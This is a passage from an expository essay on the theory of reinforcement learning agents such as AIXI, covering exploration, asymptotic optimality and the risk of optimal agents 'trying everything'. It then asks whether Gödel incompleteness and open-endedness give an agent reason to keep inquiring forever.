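AIXI therefore pulls left for as long as it expects the left arm to give an average reward above 0.09. A million left pulls don't change the odds between Punisher and Ordinary, because both predict their rewards equally well. A single reward of 1 from the right arm would refute Punisher, but AIXI considers pulling that arm far too dangerous.

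The same construction works for any computable policy that keeps earning some reward. For some universal machines, even doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score by AIXI's standard. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural but have no criterion that excludes them. With the numbers above, every program for the ordinary machine would need only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

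A bad prior does much less harm in prediction than in reinforcement learning, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns how well its own policy does but may never learn how well another would have done.

### A moderate agent that gives up

AIXI's problem also arises under less extreme priors. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a much simpler Bayesian agent that also stops exploring. A safe action always yields a reward of 0.5. A risky action yields 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always yielding 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards of 1 starting at step i, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before,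 so the next reward carries a tenth of the total weight.

At step 0, always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once is worth 1 if it already gives reward, which has probability 1/4, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 otherwise. The average is 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that this action will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Another try, then or later, is worth at most 1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent keeps getting half the reward it could.

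This agent has reasonable beliefs and no difficulty calculating what they imply. It stops exploring because it is so impatient that losing one more reward outweighs a small chance of a large gain.

### Asymptotic optimality

An agent needs time to learn, so we ask only that its value eventually approach that of the best policy in every environment of some class. If the gap between the two values shrinks to zero, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. If only the average of the gap over time shrinks to zero, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, and may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. With the two slot machines, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling right must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only has to pull right on a fraction of steps that approaches 1.

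Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Orseau's proof relies on the fact that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, as the agent with the risky action does. The dogmatic prior causes a more extreme failure, and Meulemans and colleagues still used it in 2025 as their main example of how AIXI can fail.

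Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better. They considered all deterministic computable environments and proved the following:

- No agent that makes no random choices is strongly asymptotically optimal, if its discounts are computable.
- No such agent that is itself computable is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- For some far-sighted discounts, no such agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.
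- With geometric discounting, an uncomputable agent with some random choices is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The result about computable agents uses the same diagonal argument as matching pennies. The environment runs the agent's program to find out which action the agent will take, then rewards only the other actions.

As in that game, choosing at random helps only a little. Lattimore and Hutter thought it unlikely that a computable agent with access to randomness could be weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that a simple change to the proof extends the result to agents that make random choices.

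Strong optimality is difficult for a different reason. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent that makes no random choices must reach a step after which it never again chooses "down" many times in a row. Now suppose a second environment is identical, except that a long run of "down" after that step unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never discovers the higher reward. This argument need not apply to an agent that makes random choices, since its probability of exploring can shrink to 0 while it still explores infinitely often.

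In the far-sighted case, Lattimore and Hutter weight the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so a reward that takes t steps to unlock is still worth having. The agent would therefore have to keep making searches about as long as it has already run. These searches take up too large a share of its time for it to do well even on average.

### When to explore, and how

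Occasional random actions are not enough in such a wide class of environments. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, but an action reveals something useful only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent will explore on those steps an average of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time in total, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it never will. It can also easily miss rewards that require several exploratory actions in a row. The chance of ten in a row starting at about step t is roughly 1/t^10, so the agent may well never take ten in a row.

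Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents deal with this by ignoring rewards and choosing actions for what they reveal. One version seeks entropy, meaning observations that it can't predict. This works in deterministic environments, but a machine that tosses coins will fascinate the agent forever. Another version seeks information, which it measures by how much it expects its beliefs about the environment to change. If w is the probability of an environment before an observation and w′ the probability after it, the information gained is

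Σ w′ log₂(w′/w), summed over all environments.

Suppose an agent thinks two maps of a building are equally likely to be right. Opening a door that shows which one is right raises one probability from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the other to 0, so the agent gains log₂ 2, or one bit, of information. The agent gains no information about the maps by watching a coin toss that is fair whichever map is right.

An agent that only seeks information never uses what it learns to earn rewards. Several agents therefore switch between exploring and earning:

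| Agent | When it explores | What it then does | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | starts a burst at step n with probability 1/n | acts at random for about log n steps | weak, in deterministic environments |
| BayesExp | when the best plan's expected information is above a threshold that shrinks to 0 | follows that plan for a whole planning horizon | weak |
| Thompson sampling | has no separate exploration phase | draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true for a while | weak |
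| Inq | at each step, with a probability that depends on the expected information | takes one step of an informative expedition | strong, if its horizon doesn't keep growing |

Lattimore devised BayesExp by adding information-seeking to AIXI. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less often over time. Leike and Hutter doubt that BayesExp is limit computable, but they construct a limit-computable version that uses plans that are only nearly the most informative or rewarding. This version is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments under suitable discounting. An algorithm can therefore approximate, in the limit, an agent with this guarantee, although no computable agent can have it.

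With Thompson sampling, the agent with the dogmatic prior would eventually draw an environment in which the right arm is better and pull that arm, and the first reward would refute Punisher. In general, the probability of the true environment almost certainly never falls to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with that environment's best policy. The agent also draws false environments in which it could do better, and finds out that they are false.

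Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, considers expeditions of every length m. It takes a given step of an m-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the information it expected from the whole expedition when it began. This probability is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for each step of a two-step expedition. Because Inq decides again at every step, it completes a given two-step expedition with probability at most 1/144. Random decisions let its exploration fade away without stopping at any definite time. The earlier proof that strong optimality is impossible had ruled this out only for agents without randomness.

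Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of these agents in small simulated grids, where one cell gave a reward on 75 per cent of visits. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 by 20 grid. It planned only six steps ahead, so when it sampled an environment with the reward further away than that, it moved at random instead of heading for new cells.

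### The price of trying everything

These guarantees are dangerous if some mistakes can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless nearly perfect rewards are attainable forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually tries everything. More exactly, if a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it, the agent will almost certainly carry out any given computable plan of fixed length in that situation infinitely often.

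Suppose a factory robot has pressed a red button five times and received no reward. Some computable environment fits everything the robot has seen, but gives the highest reward forever after a sixth press. If the robot never presses the button again, it won't be optimal in that environment. It can't rule the environment out, so it has to press again. After the sixth press, the same argument applies to the seventh.

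If each press has at least some fixed chance of destroying the robot, one of them almost certainly will. The robot can avoid this only if opportunities to destroy itself stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer has such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't do anything dangerous has probably lost most of its abilities. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, covering only opportunities that keep arising on a fixed fraction of steps.

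"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of these cases. A robot behind a barrier that permanently keeps it away from the red button may still do useful work, just as a chess program plays no worse because it can't destroy itself. The theorem also gives no time by which destruction must happen. But it covers every event, so an agent that could repeatedly cause some other disaster would eventually cause it too. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way, even when nearly perfect rewards are attainable.

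Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was. Exploring is much less risky if the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike proves that in such environments, under suitable discounting, the total reward Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so the average loss approaches zero.

For environments without this safety, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. But it may never discover something good that the mentor would not have tried, and it is only as safe as the mentor's choices. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better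 than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The risks of exploring such environments make AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more sensible, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

### A bandit with nothing uncomputable in it

Researchers call a choice between slot machines a bandit problem. Suppose the left machine always pays 50 cents, and the right machine pays either $1 every time or nothing every time. The agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the right machine pays $1. If it has only one pull, it should choose left, since the right machine is worth 30 cents on average. If it has ten, always choosing left earns $5. Trying the right machine first, and switching to the left if it pays nothing, earns $10 if the right machine pays and $4.50 if not, or $6.15 on average.

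The agent can work all this out with a few lines of arithmetic, but it still needs to explore because it does not know which kind of arm it faces. It could not find this out with a faster computer, a stronger theory or even a device that solved the halting problem, so this part of the need to explore comes entirely from ignorance of the world.

Now suppose the agent has the right arm's code, and the arm pays $1 on every pull if a very long calculation gives an even number, and nothing otherwise. The agent can find out by doing the calculation, or it can pull the arm once and risk 50 cents. If the calculation would cost more than 50 cents, pulling the arm is better, and exploration replaces a calculation that the agent could do in principle.

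Suppose the right arm runs Antihydra, the six-state machine from the Busy Beaver game, for one step per round. The arm pays nothing until Antihydra halts and $1 every time after that. Nobody knows whether Antihydra ever halts, so the agent doesn't know whether the arm will ever pay. If the agent pulled the arm in round 1,000, it would learn only whether Antihydra had halted by then, which it could learn without giving up 50 cents by running its own copy of the machine. Trying the arm is therefore useless unless running the copy takes too much computation. A proof that Antihydra runs forever would let the agent stop checking, so the agent might have reason to look for new proof methods or axioms.

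AIXI can calculate anything its definition requires and still gets stuck on the left arm, so the need to explore doesn't depend on a lack of computing power. The need to explore *forever* doesn't depend on uncomputable questions either, because the argument about the red button uses only environments of the form "the nth press brings the highest reward", each of which takes a few lines of code. Exploration never ends because there are infinitely many such environments and no amount of experience rules them all out.

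Uncomputability limits what exploration can achieve. Inq is computable for a finite list of computable environments. But no computable agent, however it explores, is asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, because one of those environments runs the agent's program and rewards whichever action the agent is least likely to take.

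## Whether inexhaustible mathematics is a reason to keep inquiring

An agent that can't rule out a reward for the next press of a button may have reason to keep pressing forever, and that reason has nothing to do with uncomputable questions. Several logicians and physicists have looked for a different reason for endless inquiry in mathematics itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every sound theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so there is always more to find.
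2. Some of it is worth finding.
3. Inquiry can reach it.
4. An agent therefore has reason never to stop inquiring.

Gödel's theorem establishes line 1. Lines 2 and 3 need arguments of their own.

### Creative mathematics

In 1944 the logician Emil Post described a mechanical way to go beyond any given theory. Suppose a program L lists only programs that never halt when run on their own text. Let Q be a program that takes the text of a program P and halts exactly when P appears on L's list. If L listed Q, Q would halt on its own text, and the list would be wrong. So L never lists Q, and Q never halts on its own text, like Seeker, the program in the proof of Gödel's theorem. Post called the set of programs that do halt on their own text "creative", and concluded that mathematical thinking must remain "essentially creative".

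But writing Q takes no creativity, because a program can add Q to the list, construct the next missing program in the same way, and go on forever. A program can also produce the list that includes all these additions, so that list is missing a program too. Creativity would be needed only to go beyond every mechanical way of repeating Post's step.

In *Doing Mathematics Differently*, Chaitin (2016) argues that every theory has finite complexity, roughly the number of bits in its axioms, while pure mathematics has infinite complexity. His main example is Ω, the probability that a program halts when each of its bits is chosen by a coin toss, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Computing the first N binary digits of Ω takes a program of about N bits. Proving what those digits are takes about N bits of axioms, so a theory can do little better than assume them outright.

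Chaitin concludes that mathematics is "quasi-empirical", a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Like physicists, mathematicians may adopt an unproved statement because it organises what they know. This is exploration in the sense of trying new axioms. Cryptographers already rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, which someone could still refute.

In his essays on "fun theory" from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether people who lived for an enormously long time would run out of worthwhile novelty. A slightly larger version of a puzzle they already know how to solve would not count. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, he imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe containing a vast civilisation. This civilisation could become very good at mathematics, but other 400-bit programs would still baffle it.

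### Unending physics

In 2004 the physicist Freeman Dyson extended the argument from mathematics to science. *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Silver, 2004) quotes a book review in which he gives Gödel's theorem as a reason for believing that science is inexhaustible, since mathematics is part of science.

Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, finds Dyson's view of inexhaustibility strange, because Dyson also insists that theories make testable predictions. In the review that presents this view, Dyson calls a theory of quantum gravity pointless because nobody is likely to be able to observe a single graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. But a mathematical statement that current axioms leave open need not affect any observation either.

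Davis (2004), in *Re: Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, objects that Dyson confuses a theory of all physical phenomena with a theory that settles every statement in its language. Once formalised, even a correct theory of all physical phenomena might leave some statements open, and a stronger underlying logic would settle each of these.

Stephen Hawking drew a conclusion like Dyson's. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) asks whether we will ever find a complete set of laws of nature that would let us predict the future to any accuracy from the state of the universe at one time. Because we and our models are part of the universe, a physical theory refers to itself, so we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. Hawking once hoped for an ultimate theory but became glad that the search would never end, because "without it, we would stagnate".

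By Hawking's own definition, though, laws can be complete even if mathematics is not. Antihydra, the six-state machine from the Busy Beaver game, is like a tiny universe whose laws are completely known. From its current state, we can calculate its state after any number of steps. Nobody knows whether it ever halts, but even if ZFC can't settle this, we could still use its laws to predict every step correctly. An agent inside a universe may be unable to predict its own next choice even if it knows every law that governs it, but this doesn't make the laws incomplete.

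The logician Solomon Feferman objected to Dyson's argument in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*. He pointed out that any theory people accept has infinitely many provable statements, of which they have proved only finitely many at any moment. He added that experience shows progress depends enormously on using accepted principles ingeniously, rather than on finding new ones. Feferman was happy to rejoice with Dyson in "that kind of inexhaustibility as well".

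The history of S(5) supports Feferman. Finding the value took decades and many new methods, yet the proof uses nothing beyond ZF. Mathematicians would have endless work of this kind even if their axioms settled every question.

### Whether inquiry can reach unprovable truths

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if we keep strengthening a theory by adding the statement that it is consistent. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent", and so on. Combining all of these gives a theory at stage ω, the first stage after all the finite ones. Adding the statement that this theory is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and we can continue through further ordinals. Turing called such systems ordinal logics.

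To work with stage ω, a theory needs a name for it, in the form of a program that lists the earlier stages. Many programs do this, and Turing found that the choice of program matters a great deal. Suppose P is a program that in fact never halts. Let E be a program that does the following for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- Run P for n steps.
- If P hasn't halted, list Tₙ.
- If P has halted, list the stage that comes right after the one E itself names. (E can refer to itself because it can obtain its own code.)

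Let U be the theory that combines everything E lists, and let U⁺ be U plus "U is consistent". U⁺ can reason like this:

1. Suppose P halts. Then E lists U⁺, so U contains the axiom "U is consistent".
2. U then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem U is inconsistent.
3. But U is consistent, by the extra axiom of U⁺. So P never halts.

Since P never halts, E lists exactly T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. U⁺ is therefore a version of stage ω + 1, and all its axioms are true. The same construction works for any program that never halts, so every true statement that a program never halts has a proof in some version of stage ω + 1.

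The difficulty posed by incompleteness is still there, hidden in the name. We can trust U⁺ as stage ω + 1 only if we know that E lists nothing but the finite stages, which is true only if P never halts. So we would have to know that P never halts before we could rely on the proof.

Feferman extended the result in 1962 by adding a stronger principle at each stage: for any property F, if the theory proves F(n) for each number n, then every number has F. With suitable names for the stages, this yields every truth of arithmetic, and a single path through the stages is enough to prove them all. But no program can follow that path, because by listing the theorems along the way it would list exactly the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. In the same year, Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that some other paths leave truths unproved even though they pass through every ordinal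 that a program can represent.

A computable agent can still go beyond its present theory. If PA is sound, the agent can start with PA and repeatedly add the statement that its current theory is consistent. Each added statement is true, and the previous theory couldn't prove it. This is enough for a weak form of line 3, that there is always another truth the agent can learn. But it can't learn every truth this way, and it may never learn the one it cares about.

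Observation doesn't easily help either. *Complexity and Intelligence* imagines a light in the sky that flashes correct answers to halting questions. An agent would have no good reason to believe the answers unless it could already check them. Yudkowsky guesses that even a human civilisation with infinite space and time might never agree on the Busy Beaver number for machines with more than 15 or 20 states, and surely not for machines with 100. An equally powerful civilisation would fit inside a machine with fewer than 100 states.

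No theorem shows that any particular question is beyond all inquiry. Alvir told Wolchover that even the continuum hypothesis provides very little evidence of "absolutely undecidable" problems. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen suggested that mathematical knowledge ranges gradually from facts beyond doubt to increasingly uncertain hypotheses. An agent willing to accept uncertain hypotheses can draw more conclusions than one that insists on proof, but it will sometimes be wrong.

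### Endless truths and limited agents

A theory can have infinitely many theorems without being incomplete. One example is the theory of addition without multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger proved complete and decidable in 1929. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any method for deciding whether a statement is a theorem of this theory needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, some statements of 100 characters would take at least 10^308 steps.

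Even a finite subject can outlast a real agent. Chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions. An agent that studied a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to get through them all, so it would run out of time or energy long before it finished, just as it would with arithmetic.

An endless supply of mathematical truths may still be dull. Chaitin compares the digits of Ω to coin tosses, because no digit has a reason simpler than the digit itself. Learning the next digit explains nothing and reveals no pattern. Together, the digits could in principle be useful, since the first N of them determine which programs of up to N bits halt. But the time needed to extract those answers grows faster than any computable function of N, so an agent given the digits could do very little with them.

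Even interesting discoveries may not be worth the resources they take. Suppose the first year of an inquiry is worth 8 units to an agent, the second 4, the third 2 and so on, and each year uses resources worth 1.5 units. The agent should stop after three years, even though there is always something valuable left to find. To conclude that the agent should never stop, we would have to assume that some further inquiry is always worth more than the resources it uses and more than anything else the agent could do.

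Whether inexhaustible mathematics is a reason to keep inquiring depends on the agent's goals. Hawking valued discovery for its own sake, so an end to it would have been a loss to him. A program that looks after a greenhouse has reason to study plant diseases, but once the plants are safe, open questions in number theory give it no reason to continue. It could accept Gödel's theorem and stop inquiring without making a mistake.

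Whatever an agent values, rivals can give it a reason to keep learning. *Gödel's Legacy* gives the example of computer viruses. No program can detect every possible virus, so attackers and defenders may go on inventing better methods forever. The post attributes this to undecidability, but it also notes that detecting viruses of limited length is decidable, though very hard. That difficulty would be enough to keep the contest going for as long as anyone takes part. Undecidability also doesn't force the defender to keep competing, because one who can manage with programs that come with a proof of safety could refuse all others.

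### Definitions of open-endedness

Machine learning researchers call a system "open-ended" if it keeps producing something new. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed that a system is open-ended to an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. It is novel if the observer finds later products harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable if seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions.

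A very simple process meets both conditions. A counter moves one square to the right each time a coin lands heads and one to the left each time it lands tails. The further ahead we predict its position, the larger our average error. But as we watch more of the tosses, we can predict its position at any given later time more accurately. The process isn't inventive, and only the coin's randomness is uncomputable.

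Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make a related criticism, that novelty and learnability don't guarantee that an agent gets better at anything. They ask instead how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

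B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A with expected reward at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the amount of information that the action carries about θ. Suppose one of two levers pays $1 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent needs no information to get an expected reward of 50 cents, because it can choose at random. To get an expected reward of $1, it needs one bit, because it must know which lever is the good one.

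Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards over T rounds grow at least in proportion to T. A slot-machine problem with finitely many arms isn't open-ended, because naming the best arm takes a limited number of bits (at most three for eight arms). A problem with infinitely many arms and independent payoffs isn't open-ended either, because the average grows no faster than the logarithm of T.

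Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable linear bandit". It has infinitely many switches, and the agent turns on finitely many of them in each round. Each switch has a fixed value, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. About 16 per cent of the switches have positive values. If an agent knows a switch's value and turns the switch on only when that value is positive, it gains about 0.083 on average. Learning the values of 12 more switches therefore raises the expected reward by about 1, and there are always more switches to learn about.

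Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here because it draws a possible value for every switch and then must turn on every switch with a positive value, and there are infinitely many of these. A modified version succeeds. A variant in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so open-endedness doesn't require rewards to grow without limit.

Neither definition needs undecidability. In the insatiable bandit, learning never ends because the agent faces infinitely many independent facts, each learnable by experiment. Zhu and Van Roy's definition even leaves out mathematical discovery. Suppose a lever pays only if a certain digit of Ω is 1. The digit is fixed, so choosing correctly carries no information about anything random, and the bit-equivalent is zero. To count such a discovery, we would have to treat the digit as uncertain, as a logical inductor does when it assigns a probability to an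 unproved statement.

### From incompleteness to collective search

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that incompleteness can drive open-ended intelligence, especially in groups. Their agent reasons in a theory until it makes little further progress, then uses its failed proofs to build a new theory.

Suppose the agent can't settle a statement X but proves that X is true exactly when B and C are both true. If the theory settled B and C, it would settle X too, so if X is independent, at least one of B and C is independent. If B is, the agent can try one theory with B as an axiom and another with "not B", and both are consistent if the original theory is. In practice the agent can't tell whether B is independent or just hard to prove, so some of its new theories may contain contradictions. Any consistent theory it adopts will have its own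 independent statements, so the process can continue.

These steps are sound, but they don't show that the agent will discover anything worthwhile. For that, Hegelich and colleagues assume "persistent algorithmic novelty", meaning that each new theory contains information that no program could have computed from the earlier ones. This assumption doesn't follow from incompleteness, because a short program can extend a theory forever by repeatedly adding the statement that the latest version is consistent. Each new theory then settles a question that the last one left open, even though the same program generates them all.

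An agent could get the missing information by tossing a coin. If it used the coin to choose between each of a series of independent statements and its negation, its history would gain about one bit of information per toss. That would satisfy a weaker version of the assumption that Hegelich and colleagues say is sufficient for their main theorem. *Complexity and Intelligence* notes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also increases an agent's complexity. But after 20 tosses, the chance that all the new axioms are true would be less than one in a million. Hegelich and colleagues' agent discards theories that turn out to be inconsistent, but a consistent theory can include a false axiom, such as "PA is inconsistent".

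The agent's motive to continue is another assumption, because its designers gave it a rule to move to a new theory whenever progress slows. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that incompleteness shows only that the sequence of theories can be continued indefinitely, "not that it must be". They also regard computation used on unsolvable questions as the main source of new ideas. Failed attempts can be useful, as they were in the work on S(5), but the questions there turned out to be solvable with the existing axioms.

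The main theorem is that no fixed program running without outside input can produce a history with persistent novelty. The program's code and the number n are enough to describe its first n theories. The code has a fixed length and n takes only about log₂ n bits, but persistent novelty requires the information in the history to grow in proportion to n.

Hegelich and colleagues therefore turn to groups of agents that share an external memory. Without such a memory, a finite group of finite agents must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An unlimited memory prevents this but doesn't create the missing information. If only the agents write to the memory, a single fixed program could simulate both, so the theorem still applies.

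New information has to come from outside the group. Hegelich and colleagues suggest that agents with different purposes notice different things in their surroundings and can tell the others what they missed. The agents need enough in common to understand one another, but if they are all alike, adding more of them brings nothing new. This is a good reason, independent of incompleteness, for a group to include different kinds of inquirers. Two botanists who survey a meadow and a marsh will learn more by comparing notes than two who survey the same meadow, even if every question they ask is decidable.
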